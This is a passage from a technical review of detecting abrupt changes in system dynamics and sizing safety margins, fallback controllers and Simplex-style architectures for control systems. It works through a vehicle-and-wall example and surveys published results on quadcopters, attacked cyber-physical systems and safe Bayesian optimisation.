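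For the vehicle, suppose the designer expects one jump a day and describes its possible size by a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 m/s. If the readings after the jump average −0.6 m/s, the probability that a jump has occurred passes one half after about 24 readings, or 0.48 seconds. This is only about three readings more than if the size of the jump were known. The prediction hardly changes at first. After nine readings, when the vehicle hits the wall, the probability of a jump is still below one in ten thousand, because a jump at any given moment was so unlikely beforehand. A higher assumed hazard would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

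Han, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection*, criticise Bayesian detectors for giving no bound on their error rate and for depending heavily on the chosen parameters. They add a likelihood-ratio test for GPs that checks the Bayesian detector's results. The test's threshold must be above one value to limit false alarms and below another to limit missed changes. When the old and new behaviour are too similar, the first value can exceed the second, and then no threshold can guarantee both limits.

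### A trigger built from the error band

Brunzema, von Rohr and colleagues (2022), in *Event-triggered Time-Varying Bayesian Optimization*, use the GP's own error band as a detector. Their algorithm searches for the best setting of a system that changes over time. After each measurement y at a setting x, it deletes all earlier data if

|y − μ(x)| > √ρ · (σ(x) + s), with ρ = 2 ln( π²t² / (3δ) )

where t counts the measurements since the last deletion. The term with σ(x) allows for the model's uncertainty and the term with s for the noise. If the function never changes, the probability that the trigger ever fires is at most δ, however long the run.

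Limiting the probability of any false alarm during the whole run to δ is a much stronger guarantee than allowing one false alarm a day, and it requires a threshold that grows over time. Like Teutsch and colleagues, Brunzema and colleagues divide δ over all measurements in shares that shrink as 1/t², so later tests must be stricter than earlier ones.

With δ = 0.1, the value used in all their experiments, the vehicle's threshold is 3.0 m/s after 1,000 measurements and 3.7 m/s after an hour. The longer the system has run without a change, the larger a jump has to be to set off the trigger. The jump of 0.6 m/s has less than one chance in a thousand of ever setting it off, because the trigger tests each reading separately, like the Shewhart chart, and the GP's average slowly shifts toward the new readings. The growing threshold matters less than these two problems, since a CUSUM total with the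 same guarantee would need a threshold of about 28 after an hour and would still have an expected delay of 0.8 seconds.

The trigger suits tasks in which the measurement error is small compared with the change. In a simulation of a pole balancing on a cart, Brunzema and colleagues increased the friction in the bearing by a factor of 2.5 after 100 steps. Over 50 runs, their algorithm detected the change and adapted to it better than the methods that assumed a constant rate of change.

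Holzapfel and colleagues use this trigger for their quadcopters. They note that its threshold can be large while the algorithm is exploring, because the algorithm then picks the settings with the highest uncertainty. So the trigger is least sensitive when the quadcopter is trying unfamiliar settings. They accept that it misses some changes, which they consider insignificant. The trigger also tests the model only at the setting in use, so it cannot detect a change anywhere else.

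### Changes that the controller hides

In a control system, the commands affect how much can be learned from the measurements, whereas the classical theory assumes that the data do not depend on what the detector or anyone else does. For example, suppose that c drops from 0 to −0.5 for the vehicle with slipping wheels, whose gap changes at the rate u + cu + d. The wheels then deliver only half the commanded speed, so each prediction error shifts by 0.5u and the divergence is u²/2 per sample. With one false alarm a day, the detector takes 0.6 seconds on average to detect the change if the vehicle drives at 1 m/s and a minute if it drives at 0.1 m/s. If the vehicle is at rest, the detector never detects the change.

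According to Xie and colleagues, the shortest expected detection delay when samples depend on each other is about ln γ / I, where I is the long-run average score per sample after the change. This result requires I to be positive, but I is zero if the controller keeps the vehicle stationary. Safety filters slow a machine near the edge of the safe set, so they reduce the evidence about its motors and brakes where a fault would matter most.

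A change can also affect only states the system is not visiting. If ice forms on one stretch of road, a car elsewhere gets no evidence of it. By the two-worlds argument, no statistic can detect the ice from that car's data, so the car has to arrive at a speed that is safe with or without ice.

### The cost of looking for changes

A controller can gather the missing evidence by adding test signals to its commands. Muthirayan, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Change Point Detection Approach for Online Control*, add random noise to every command of a linear system with unknown, changing dynamics. They divide the run into blocks, estimate the system's response afresh in each block, and declare a change if the latest estimate differs from an earlier one since the last alarm by more than

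2β / (σ√N)

where β is a constant, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and N is the number of samples used per block. More noise or longer blocks make smaller changes detectable, but noise disturbs the control and long blocks delay the alarm. For Γ changes in T steps, the theorem uses N = (T/Γ)^0.8 and σ = (Γ/T)^0.2. With one change in an hour at 50 samples a second, a block lasts more than five minutes.

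Their purpose is to limit regret, so a delay of five minutes is acceptable. They assume that the system is stable without the controller, so it stays within some bounds while the detector collects data. They do not consider forbidden states.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) adds a separate change detector to any suitable algorithm that learns in episodes. At regular intervals it inserts a probing episode, in which every action is random, and uses the results only to look for changes. For each combination of state, action and step within the episode, it records the rewards and next states and applies a test such as the GLR to each record. If a test raises an alarm, DARLING deletes all records and restarts the learning algorithm. The random actions are necessary because a good learning algorithm rarely takes actions it estimates to be inferior, so a change in one of them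 would otherwise go undetected.

In problems with S states, A actions, H steps per episode and T episodes, the share of probing episodes is

√(kSAH) / (2√T · ln²T)

where k is 1 at the start and increases by 1 with each restart. More probing would sacrifice more reward, and less would delay the alarms. Gerogiannis and colleagues prove that with this share, and under certain conditions, the regret is as low as any algorithm can guarantee, up to logarithmic factors. In simulations of 50,000 episodes, some with several hundred changes, DARLING earned more reward than all the other methods on every benchmark with abrupt changes.

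One condition of the proof is that changes are far enough apart for the detector to collect sufficient samples in between, which can take very long. For a small problem with 20 states, 4 actions and 10 steps per episode, the formula gives one probing episode in about 1,850, or 27 over 50,000 episodes. At any given step, the least visited state comes up with a probability of at most 1/20, and DARLING tries a particular action there with a probability of 1/4. Over the whole run, it therefore collects on average at most about a third of a sample for that combination of step, state and action, and would almost certainly miss a change confined to it. Gerogiannis and colleagues acknowledge that almost all their experiments violate the conditions of the proof. DARLING may do well anyway because most changes affect many combinations at once.

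Other guarantees in this field can be even further from practice. MASTER, an earlier method, looks for changes indirectly, by checking whether the learner's reward falls below the level its regret bound guarantees. Gerogiannis and colleagues calculate that in their simplest test problems, MASTER needs more than 10¹⁹ episodes before its detector can raise any alarm. They also found an error in MASTER's proof that they believe cannot be fixed.

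### Can a system probe safely?

DARLING's random actions do no harm in a simulation that resets after each episode, but a vehicle 10 cm from a wall cannot safely choose its commands at random. It can pass its test commands through the safety filter, but this limits what it can learn from them. Suppose the vehicle with slipping wheels tests its grip by rapidly alternating between driving towards the wall and away from it at speed v. If the estimated push is zero, the filter requires u − 0.1 ≥ −h, so it allows a speed v towards the wall only when the vehicle is at least v + 0.1 metres away.

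| Test speed v | Expected delay until the vehicle detects the loss of half its grip | Smallest distance from the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | 0.1 m |
| 0.1 m/s | 61 s | 0.2 m |
| 0.2 m/s | 15 s | 0.3 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 2.4 s | 0.6 m |
| 1 m/s | 0.6 s | 1.1 m |

These tests require the vehicle to keep extra distance from the wall, even if its grip never changes. A better test pattern reduces that extra distance. At about 30 cm, the vehicle could briefly drive away at 1 m/s and return at 0.2 m/s, which would cut the expected delay from 15 seconds to about 3.

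The filter checks each test command against the old model, but the command also has to be safe if the dynamics have already changed. A loss of grip doesn't make the command unsafe, because the vehicle then moves less than intended in both directions. If the motor runs in reverse, as in one of the faults that Alegre and colleagues simulated, a command to drive away from the wall at 1 m/s sends the vehicle towards it. The prediction error is then 2 m/s, or four standard deviations, so a detector prepared for this fault needs only about two samples. The vehicle moves about 4 cm in that time, which is acceptable at 30 cm from the wall.

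Probing can therefore be safe if evidence of a fault arrives before the test command does serious harm. This is not always possible. For example, Saligrama's worn device uses up its heat reserve as fast as it produces evidence.

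## How long is the system unprotected, and how much margin does that cost?

The vehicle is unprotected from the moment the dynamics change until the controller again acts on a bound that is true of the new dynamics. An alarm alone does not end this window, because the filter still checks every command against a false bound. How far the vehicle can move during the window determines the safety margin c, the distance from the edge of the safe set that the filter has to keep in normal operation.

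### What the window consists of

The system is unprotected until the change is detected, the controller switches to a different rule, and the motors carry out the new commands. If the designer has not prepared a rule that stays valid after the change, the system also stays unprotected while it learns one.

*A Timing-Based Framework for Designing Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems under Safety Constraint* (Al Maruf, Niu and colleagues, 2022) divides the time after a cyberattack in a similar way. The attacker takes over the controller and can send any commands the actuators can execute. The mathematics is much the same as for a change in the dynamics, because in both cases h can fall at a limited rate for a limited time. One of the designs the paper analyses, BFT++, detects an intrusion by running several deliberately different copies of the control software, so that the intrusion crashes one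 of them. In the worst case the crash comes after two control cycles, and restoring the software from a backup takes two more, so the machine has to tolerate four cycles without correct control. *An Analytical Framework for Control Synthesis of Cyber-Physical Systems with Safety Guarantee* (2022) notes that the number of cycles a machine can tolerate depends on its state as well as its dynamics.

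Switching can take longer than detection. Abbas, Wang and Xu (2026), in *RISK*, describe a water tank with an alarm at level 90 and a capacity of 100. An attacker increases the inflow and blocks the drain when the level is just below 90. The control system checks the level only once per cycle, so the water reaches 96 before recovery begins. The inlet valve then takes about three seconds to close, while the level rises by 1.5 units per second, so the tank overflows even though the alarm worked and the operator responded correctly.

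A delay between a command and its effect also adds to the switching time. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) point out in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that a controller cannot alter the commands it has already sent, so the system keeps following them until the delay has passed. Their filter therefore predicts the state at the end of the delay and checks safety there. But the prediction requires an accurate model of the dynamics, so a jump makes it wrong when safety depends on it most.

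If the designer knows that the push never exceeds 0.6 m/s, the filter can adopt the worst-case condition u − 0.6 ≥ −αh one sampling step after the alarm. Without a known limit, the filter has to measure the new push first, and the 500 readings needed for the original error band take ten seconds. A rougher bound needs only 25 new readings, which take half a second. Their average is within 0.28 m/s of the true push with a probability of 99.5%, although this probability applies only to that one moment.

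Methods that work without an alarm can also leave the system unprotected for a time. AL-Sunni and colleagues compare several models by their prediction errors over the last W measurements, so readings from before a change influence the comparison until W new ones have replaced them.

### From the jump to the wall

Let Δ be the size of the jump towards the wall, here 0.6 m/s, and suppose that the estimate of the push was exact before the jump and has hardly moved since. The filter still requires u ≥ −αh + ε, but the gap now changes at the rate u − Δ. The filter therefore enforces only

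dh/dt ≥ −αh − (Δ − ε)

The difference Δ − ε, or 0.5 m/s, is the part of the jump that the error band does not cover. If the ordinary controller keeps driving towards the wall, the gap shrinks as fast as this inequality allows. Solving the equation for a starting gap h₀ gives the time until the vehicle hits the wall:

t = (1/α) ln(1 + αh₀/(Δ − ε))

From 10 cm this is 0.18 seconds, as before, and from 20 cm it is 0.34 seconds. If the designer accepts one false alarm a day, the alarm takes 0.42 seconds on average, which is too late in both cases. The vehicle has to be at least 26 cm from the wall for an alarm with this average delay to come in time.

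Other researchers calculate similar time limits for more complicated machines. *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (2017) presents a controller that restarts regularly to remove intruders. After each restart, it calculates how soon it must restart again to prevent an attacker with full control from reaching a forbidden state. For a laboratory helicopter, the permitted time is longest in the middle of the safe region. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) measures the limit in monitoring cycles. In its driving example, a car can misjudge its risk for two cycles in the state "safer", one in "safe", and none in "unsafe" before it violates the required distance.

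### The margin that a window requires

To keep the vehicle further away in normal running, the filter replaces h with h − c in its condition:

u + d̂ − ε ≥ −α(h − c)

As long as the error band is correct, a gap that starts above c stays above c. After the jump, the same calculation as before gives

d(h − c)/dt ≥ −α(h − c) − (Δ − ε)

If the gap is exactly c when the push jumps, it can shrink by at most ((Δ − ε)/α)(1 − e^(−ατ)) during a window of length τ. The vehicle therefore survives the window if

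c ≥ ((Δ − ε)/α)(1 − e^(−ατ))

For a window of 0.42 seconds, the margin is 17 cm. If no alarm ever comes, τ is infinite, the exponential term disappears and the margin is (Δ − ε)/α, or 50 cm. With an exact estimate, the error band adds another 10 cm to the resting distance, so the vehicle rests 60 cm from the wall, the same distance as with the worst-case filter.

A jump of limited size therefore requires only a finite margin, even if it is never detected. Detecting the jump reduces that margin, so the vehicle can rest at 27 cm instead of 60 cm.

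These figures assume the estimate was exact before the jump. If it was already off by the full 0.1 m/s in the dangerous direction, Δ replaces Δ − ε in the formula, and the margins rise to 21 cm with the alarm and 60 cm without it. A designer who wants a guarantee should use these larger values. An input delay of 0.1 seconds would add at least another 3 cm.

Reducing false alarms from one an hour to one a year requires increasing the margin from 14 cm to 22 cm.

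A long learning period can cancel the benefit of the alarm. If the vehicle needs half a second after the alarm to find a usable bound, the margin rises from 17 to 30 cm. If it needs ten seconds, the margin is nearly the 50 cm it would be without an alarm.

The vehicle can avoid this loss of margin, because calculating the margin requires a limit on Δ, and that limit already provides a valid worst-case condition to use after the alarm. This does not work for every change. If a fault reverses the motor, a designer may know how fast the gap can shrink, but the filter cannot use that to determine which command increases it. The system may then have to learn how its commands act before it can recover.

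Increasing α reduces the margin without requiring a detector. With α = 5 per second, the margin without an alarm is only 10 cm, but the filter lets the vehicle approach five times as fast from any given distance as it would with α = 1 per second. A vehicle arriving at 1 m/s then has to start slowing down at 5 m/s² instead of 1 m/s². The motors, the sampling rate and any input delay limit how large α can be.

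### Margins for systems with several parts

Badr and Al Maruf (2025), in *A Scalable Design Approach to Resilient Architectures for Interconnected Cyber-Physical Systems*, prove a similar condition for systems in which an attacker can take over several parts, in any order and with any overlap. Each part i recovers within a known time Tᵢ. Until then, it can lower h at a rate of at most rᵢ, compared with how h would change under normal control. The system stays safe if it starts with h ≥ c and

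r₁T₁ + r₂T₂ + … ≤ c

The proof also assumes that the normal controller never lets h fall while h is between 0 and c. The total loss is the sum of the individual losses, so the designer does not have to check every possible sequence of attacks.

For the vehicle, multiplying the rate of 0.5 m/s by 0.42 seconds gives a margin of 21 cm instead of 17 cm. This estimate is more conservative because it uses one worst-case rate for the whole margin, whereas the vehicle's filter resists more strongly as the gap shrinks below c. Badr and Al Maruf make the estimate less conservative by dividing the margin into layers and calculating a separate rate for each.

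One example is a simulated building with three rooms, whose average temperature T has to stay between 15 and 20 °C. The safety function is h = (T − 15)(20 − T), which has a maximum of 6.25, and the margin is c = 5. Two rooms recover in 9 milliseconds and the third in 101 milliseconds. The three losses add up to at most 4.85, so the condition holds. With recovery times of about 12 and 140 milliseconds, the condition fails, and the simulated temperature fell below 15 °C.

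Keeping h above 5 confines the average temperature to between 16.4 and 18.6 °C, less than half of the permitted range. The simulated rooms cool far faster than real ones, but the example shows that even a tenth of a second without protection can require a large margin when an attacker or a fault acts quickly.

### Input-to-state safety

The 50 cm margin without an alarm is a case of a more general result. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, study what happens to the safe set when a disturbance of limited size alters the commands. They call the safe set input-to-state safe if a somewhat larger set is forward invariant:

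h(x) + γ(‖d‖) ≥ 0

Here ‖d‖ is the largest size of the disturbance, and γ is an increasing function that is zero when there is no disturbance (it is neither the information gain nor the interval between false alarms). The system may then leave the original safe set, but only by a distance that depends on the disturbance. If the controller guarantees dh/dt ≥ −αh − ι, where ι is the most that the disturbance can take away from the barrier condition, the larger set consists of all states with

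h ≥ −ι/α

For the vehicle, ι is the uncovered part of the jump, Δ − ε, so the larger set ends 50 cm past the wall. The filter therefore has to move the edge of its own set to 50 cm in front of the wall, so that the set that remains invariant after the jump ends at the wall. This margin is enough however long the disturbance lasts. If the filter is known to switch after a time τ, the margin is multiplied by 1 − e^(−ατ), which makes it smaller.

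Not every filter that is safe without disturbances has a finite margin. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u

with the requirement x ≤ 2. The command u = 0 is safe, because x then always moves towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 is added to the command when x = 2, x grows without limit, because the factor x² amplifies the disturbance more and more. With the command u = −x² instead, the same disturbance can never push x above 2.25. The vehicle does not have this problem because the push affects its speed equally at every distance from the wall.

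Freire, Jafarpour and Nicotra (2026), in *Robust Dynamic Safety Margins are Robust Control Barrier Functions*, consider input-to-state safety generally less conservative than filters that always guard against the worst disturbance. But they warn that the small violations it tends to allow may be unacceptable in safety-critical applications. Moving the edge inwards by the full distance prevents these violations but removes the advantage, as the vehicle's 60 cm resting distance shows.

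### The most expensive jump

A larger jump moves the vehicle faster but is easier to detect. Combining the margin with the formula for the average detection delay, ln γ divided by the divergence (with γ again the number of samples between false alarms), shows which effect is stronger. For 50 measurements a second with noise of standard deviation s, the average delay in seconds is

τ = 2s² ln γ / (50Δ²)

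The table gives the resulting margins for one false alarm a day, with the detector set for the jump that actually occurs.

| Size of the jump | Average delay | Margin with the alarm | Margin without an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 m/s | 6.8 s | 5 cm | 5 cm |
| 0.3 m/s | 1.7 s | 16 cm | 20 cm |
| 0.45 m/s | 0.75 s | 19 cm | 35 cm |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.42 s | 17 cm | 50 cm |
| 1 m/s | 0.15 s | 13 cm | 90 cm |
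| 2 m/s | 0.04 s | 7 cm | 190 cm |
| 10 m/s | 0.02 s (one step) | 20 cm | 990 cm |

Small jumps do little harm because the error band covers most of them, and the alarm comes too late to matter much. After a 2 m/s jump, the vehicle loses distance quickly, but only for two sampling steps. Apart from extremely large jumps, the worst are between 0.4 and 0.5 m/s, and they take up nearly 19 cm of margin. If the designer knows only that a jump will be at most 0.6 m/s, the margin should therefore be 19 cm rather than 17 cm.

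Better sensors reduce this cost considerably. With half the noise, the most expensive jump, now about 0.27 m/s, costs only 7 cm.

The margin lost rises again for very large jumps because no detector can respond before the first new measurement. For jumps above about 2.8 m/s, the delay formula gives less than one sampling step, which is impossible. Beyond that, each additional 1 m/s loses about 2 cm of margin, and jumps above 9.5 m/s lose more than 19 cm. If jump size is unbounded, no finite margin is enough. Faster sampling reduces the margin lost per metre per second but cannot make it zero.

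### Average delays and hard deadlines

Even a margin of 19 cm protects the vehicle only if the alarm takes no longer than average. Egea-Roca, Seco-Granados and colleagues (2017), in *Performance Bounds for Finite Moving Average Change Detection Applied to GNSS*, point out that the classical theory of change detection puts no hard limit on the delay. In satellite navigation, which they study, a receiver has to warn its user of a corrupted signal within a fixed time, so they count a later alarm as a missed detection. Performance standards for aircraft navigation also specify a time to alert and a worst-case probability of missing a fault, according to *Optimal Sequential Detection of Signals with Unknown Appearance and Disappearance Points* (2021).

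With a deadline of m measurements, Egea-Roca and colleagues add up the scores of the last m readings and raise an alarm when the sum passes a threshold b. The scores are the same log-likelihood ratios that CUSUM uses. If S is the sum of m scores that all come from after the change, then

P(late alarm) ≤ P(S < b)

because a sum above the threshold at the deadline guarantees an alarm by then. They prove a similar bound on the probability of a false alarm within a given period. In their simulations, this test detected changes within the deadline more reliably than the other methods they compared. For deadlines longer than one measurement, nobody had yet proved which test was best.

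For the vehicle's jump of 0.6 m/s, the scores are normally distributed, so the bound is easy to calculate. The threshold again allows about one false alarm a day.

| Deadline | Probability of a late alarm, at most | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 32% | 17 cm |
| 0.76 s | 1% | 27 cm |
| 0.92 s | 0.1% | 30 cm |

With a margin based on the average delay, the alarm thus has up to a one in three chance of coming after the deadline. Adding 10 cm to the margin reduces this chance to 1%. CUSUM needs about 0.9 seconds, and therefore 30 cm, to reach the same 1%.

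A 1% chance of a late alarm per jump may still be too high, because if the push jumps once a day, that means up to three or four late alarms a year. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (2026) describes Kaczmarek's method for bounding the probability of failure over a limited period, using a monitor's rates of missed and false alarms and the distribution of its delays. The bound applies only if the monitor's errors are random. An attacker who falsifies measurements can make a dangerous run produce the same data as a harmless one, and then no error rate describes the risk.

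### Weak actuators

The margin formula applies only if the vehicle can stop moving towards the wall once the window ends. If its motor can drive it away at 0.5 m/s at most, a push of 0.6 m/s towards the wall will still carry it there, and a larger margin only delays the collision.

Garg, Sanfelice and Cardenas (2022), in *Control barrier function based attack-recovery with provable guarantees*, consider an attacker who controls some of a machine's actuators. They explicitly assume that, throughout a layer inside the edge of the safe set, the remaining actuators are strong enough to keep the machine from moving closer to the edge, whatever the attacker does. The layer is necessary because any delay in responding at the edge itself would violate safety.

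The detector by Garg and colleagues checks how fast the machine is approaching the edge and raises an alarm when this rate exceeds the permitted limit, so it can ignore harmless attacks. They prove that it misses no dangerous attack, but the proof assumes exact measurements of the state. The vehicle's readings have an error of 0.5 m/s each, which would cause constant false alarms.

In a simulation, an attacker repeatedly took over one of a quadrotor's four motors for up to 0.93 seconds at a time, with breaks of at least 2.2 seconds. The quadrotor stayed close to its target height of 5 m with the detector and a recovery controller, but crashed without them. It also crashed, even without an attack, under an earlier controller that always assumed the motor was compromised. Garg and colleagues note that the simulation started from a state that did not meet the earlier method's requirements. Still,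 a machine may not have enough power to do its job while always guarding against the worst case, and then a larger margin cannot replace detection.

### Repeated changes

After surviving one jump, the system may be close to the safety boundary and has to regain its margin before the next jump. The plain barrier condition requires only a slow recovery. If the gap has shrunk to zero and the vehicle then moves away only as fast as required, 5% of the margin is still missing after three seconds, and the gap never quite reaches c.

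Badr and Al Maruf therefore require the controller to raise h at a rate of at least c/T whenever h is below c. The system then regains its full margin within time T. Their guarantee covers any number of attacks if each one begins at least T after the system has recovered from the last. To regain 17 cm within one second, the vehicle has to move away from the wall at 17 cm/s. The simulated building takes up to three seconds to recover from an attack that lasted a tenth of a second.

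The vehicle can shorten the time during which a second jump is dangerous by keeping the worst-case condition until it has regained its margin, because that condition makes any push of up to 0.6 m/s harmless. But it must also learn the new push before it can return to its usual distance, and a jump during the ten seconds of learning would mix data from two regimes. The dwell time must therefore cover the learning period too, unless the detector keeps running during that period and restarts the learning after each alarm.

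### Commands that act through acceleration

The vehicle in these examples stops as soon as its command changes, but most machines have momentum. Suppose a fault makes a stationary car accelerate towards a wall at 4 m/s². During a window of 0.42 seconds, the car moves 0.35 m and reaches 1.7 m/s. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 0.35 m, so the margin has to be 0.71 m, twice the distance the car covers during the window.

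Al Maruf and colleagues extend their guarantee to such systems by setting minimum values for both h and its rate of change at the start of an attack. If h starts at c₀ or more, its rate of change at c₁ or more, and its acceleration never falls below s, then after a time t

h ≥ c₀ + c₁t + st²/2

This bound is applied to each phase of the attack and recovery in turn, with the values at the end of one phase as the starting values of the next. The bound needs additional terms for systems whose commands act through higher derivatives. The theorem requires c₁ to be zero or positive, so it covers a car standing still or moving away from the wall, but not one already approaching it.

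A car approaching a wall can already be unable to avoid it when the dynamics change, like the earlier car that met ice 0.6 m from a wall. AL-Sunni and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. To protect the car, its filter would have to limit its speed in advance. At 0.6 m from the wall, the limit would be about 1.5 m/s, the highest speed from which the car could stop in that distance on ice.

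Abbas and colleagues call a system too late to recover if its recovery procedure can no longer restore a safe state when the alarm comes. Their software searches for attacks that cause this in industrial control systems, using a language model to propose attacks and a simulated controller to test them. On three test plants, 392 of 517 attacks left the system too late to recover. In 170 of these cases, the recovery procedure itself was dangerous. For example, venting gas from an overheated reactor can overload the equipment that neutralises it. In tests of two published detectors, 72% of the attacks detected by one and 80% of those detected by the other were detected too late for the system to recover. Because the software searches for such attacks, these figures do not measure how often ordinary faults would have the same result.

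*RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors for robots controlled by neural networks. In one setting, each monitor raised its alarm too late for the robot to recover in more than half of the runs where both the alarm time and the last moment for recovery were known. All the failures were tasks that the robot did not finish in time, rather than accidents. The late alarms do not prove that the monitors were slow, because the chance to recover often ended early in the run.

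## Can a fallback controller keep the system safe until a new model is learned?

Once an alarm has signaled the jump, the vehicle can switch from its learned model to the worst-case condition, which is valid for any push of up to 0.6 m/s. It can then delete its old measurements, collect new ones and return to its learned filter about ten seconds later. Until then, the worst-case condition serves as a fallback controller, a simple and cautious controller that the designer assumes to be safe in every regime. False alarms do little harm, since one a day would keep the vehicle farther from the wall than necessary for only ten seconds a day. But the scheme fails if the fallback takes over too late to prevent an accident, or if the learner cannot restart safely with almost no data.

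### The Simplex architecture

Control engineers have long paired an untrusted controller with a trusted one. Lui Sha described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). The system switches between a high-performance part and a high-assurance part, so it can use advanced features while keeping the safety of the simpler part (Crenshaw, 2008). According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers originally used Simplex to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update control software while a machine was running.

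A monitor lets the advanced controller run only while the simple one could still keep the machine safe from its current state. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller is a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre, which the monitor must start while the aircraft still has enough height to complete it.

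This design protects against errors in the advanced controller because they do not affect the simple one, but a change in the machine itself can affect both. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical failures can change the dynamics, and that the original Simplex design may then not work. For example, the car described earlier needs 0.5 m to stop on a dry road but 1 m on ice. If its monitor waits until the wall is 0.5 m away before switching to a braking controller, the switch comes too late on ice, even though the software contains no error. To be safe on both surfaces, the monitor has to switch at 1 m even on a dry road.

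For some faults, no single fallback keeps the system safe. If a push is driving the vehicle towards the wall and its motor may be running in reverse, a command to back away could prevent the collision or speed it up, depending on whether the motor is reversed.

A provably safe fallback can be hard to build even when the dynamics do not change. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) therefore proposes an architecture that guarantees safety even if the fallback contains errors, so engineers do not have to verify the fallback in advance. Instead, the system has to check at run time where the fallback would take the machine. If this check uses a model of the dynamics, an abrupt change can make the check wrong.

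Classic Simplex also never returns control to the advanced controller once the monitor has switched to the simple one, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Their version retrains the advanced controller, a neural network, while the system runs, and later returns control to it. They tested it on a simulated rover and an artificial pancreas. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) still recommends a Simplex-style loop for learning systems that meet conditions nobody anticipated before deployment.

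### Event-Triggered SafeOpt

Holzapfel and colleagues combine all four steps (alarm, fallback, reset and relearning) in Event-Triggered SafeOpt. The algorithm tunes four settings of a quadcopter's position controller. It tries one combination of settings per flight and receives a higher score the closer the quadcopter came to its waypoints.

1. The quadcopter flies with the fallback settings, which come from the manufacturer. The algorithm records the score and sets a minimum acceptable score.
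2. For a fixed number of flights, the algorithm explores with SafeOpt. It considers only settings whose predicted score, minus the error band, is above the minimum. From those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set, it picks the one it is most uncertain about.
3. After that, it uses the settings with the best predicted score.
4. After every flight, including those in step 2, the algorithm compares the score with the prediction. If the two differ by more than a threshold, it deletes all earlier data, keeps only the latest flight and goes back to step 1.

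The threshold by Brunzema and colleagues grows over time and can therefore miss changes late in a run, so Holzapfel and colleagues keep only three quarters of its allowance for the model's uncertainty and one quarter of its allowance for noise. With δ = 0.1, this reduces the noise allowance on the tenth flight from about four standard deviations to one. The trigger reacts sooner, but it no longer has a proven limit on false alarms.

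As described earlier, the safety proof assumes a fallback that is safe in every regime, an alarm for every relevant change, and settings with which the quadcopter survives the change itself. Before the change, the flights are safe with high probability by the theorem for SafeOpt. When the change comes, the algorithm detects it and the quadcopter survives, by assumption. The algorithm then returns to the fallback, which is safe in the new regime, and SafeOpt can start again from there.

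### The flight in which the change happens

The algorithm learns a flight's score only when the flight is over, so the first flight in a new regime always uses settings chosen for the old one. The system is therefore unprotected for at least one complete flight, and the proof assumes that the quadcopter survives this period.

Nothing in the algorithm makes this more likely, because it chooses settings by their scores in the old regime, and by the two-worlds argument these scores contain no information about the new one. The minimum score provides no reserve either, since it is about −1.23 with the values used in the experiments, while the fallback scores −1 or better on the paper's scale. The algorithm may therefore try settings predicted to perform clearly worse than the fallback, even before the dynamics change.

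For the vehicle, the same assumption would be that it does not reach the wall before the filter responds to the jump. This is false at 10 cm, but true at 27 cm if the alarm takes no longer than average, because the designer calculated that margin from the size of the jump and the delay. Event-Triggered SafeOpt does not calculate such a margin. It would need a limit on how far a score can fall in one change, which is what TVSafeOpt uses, and it would then have to avoid many good settings from the start.

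The assumption is more plausible for a quadcopter than for a vehicle next to a wall, because a badly tuned quadcopter usually flies inaccurately before it crashes. Holzapfel and colleagues distinguish between the minimum acceptable score and a lower, critical score at which the system fails. The gap between these scores acts as an unmeasured safety margin. Holzapfel and colleagues acknowledge that some systems cannot satisfy the assumption, and suggest adding an existing crash-prevention method to those systems.

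### The quadcopter experiments

Holzapfel and colleagues compared their algorithm with two versions of SafeOpt, one that explores for a limited number of flights and one that never stops exploring. In one test, the quadcopter flew a figure of eight until they suddenly reduced the gains of its attitude controller, which keeps it level. Reducing the gains has the same effect as using a controller that assumes the wrong moment of inertia. They multiplied the gains by 0.65 in simulation and by 0.40 on a real quadcopter, a Crazyflie 2.1.

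| Algorithm | Crashes in simulation | Crashes on hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, unlimited exploration | 50 of 50 runs | 2 of 10 runs |
| SafeOpt, limited exploration | none | 2 of 10 runs |
| Event-Triggered SafeOpt | none | none in 10 runs |

The simulation shows that it is dangerous to keep exploring with an outdated safe set. It does not show that the alarm prevented crashes, since SafeOpt with limited exploration had no alarm and did not crash either. Holzapfel and colleagues conclude from this that the change satisfied their assumption about survival, meaning that the settings the algorithm had chosen before the change happened to be safe afterwards.

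The alarm may have helped on hardware, but ten runs are too few to be sure. Even if Event-Triggered SafeOpt also crashed in one run out of five on average, it would complete ten runs without a crash about 11% of the time. An alarm based on the score of a completed flight could not have prevented a crash on a quadcopter's first flight after the change.

The other tests changed the route. When the figure of eight became an hourglass, the scores hardly changed and the trigger did not fire, so the algorithm avoided unnecessary relearning. When the new route included changes in altitude, the trigger fired, and the algorithm then found better settings than the version of SafeOpt that had stopped exploring. In all tests the change came after the exploration phase, when the threshold is substantially smaller. The experiments therefore do not show what happens if the dynamics change while the quadcopter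 is trying unfamiliar settings.

### An alarm based on the barrier itself

Scoring each flight gives a slow signal, but the detector by Garg and colleagues works while the machine is moving. It reacts when h falls too fast near the edge of the safe set.

The detector cannot measure dh/dt directly, so it compares two values of h that lie a short time τ apart:

rate ≈ (h(t) − h(t − τ)) / τ

If the second derivative of h never exceeds η in size, this approximation is wrong by at most ητ/2. The detector becomes active when h falls below a margin c. From then on, it raises an alarm if the measured rate of decrease exceeds

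αc e^(−αt) − ητ/2

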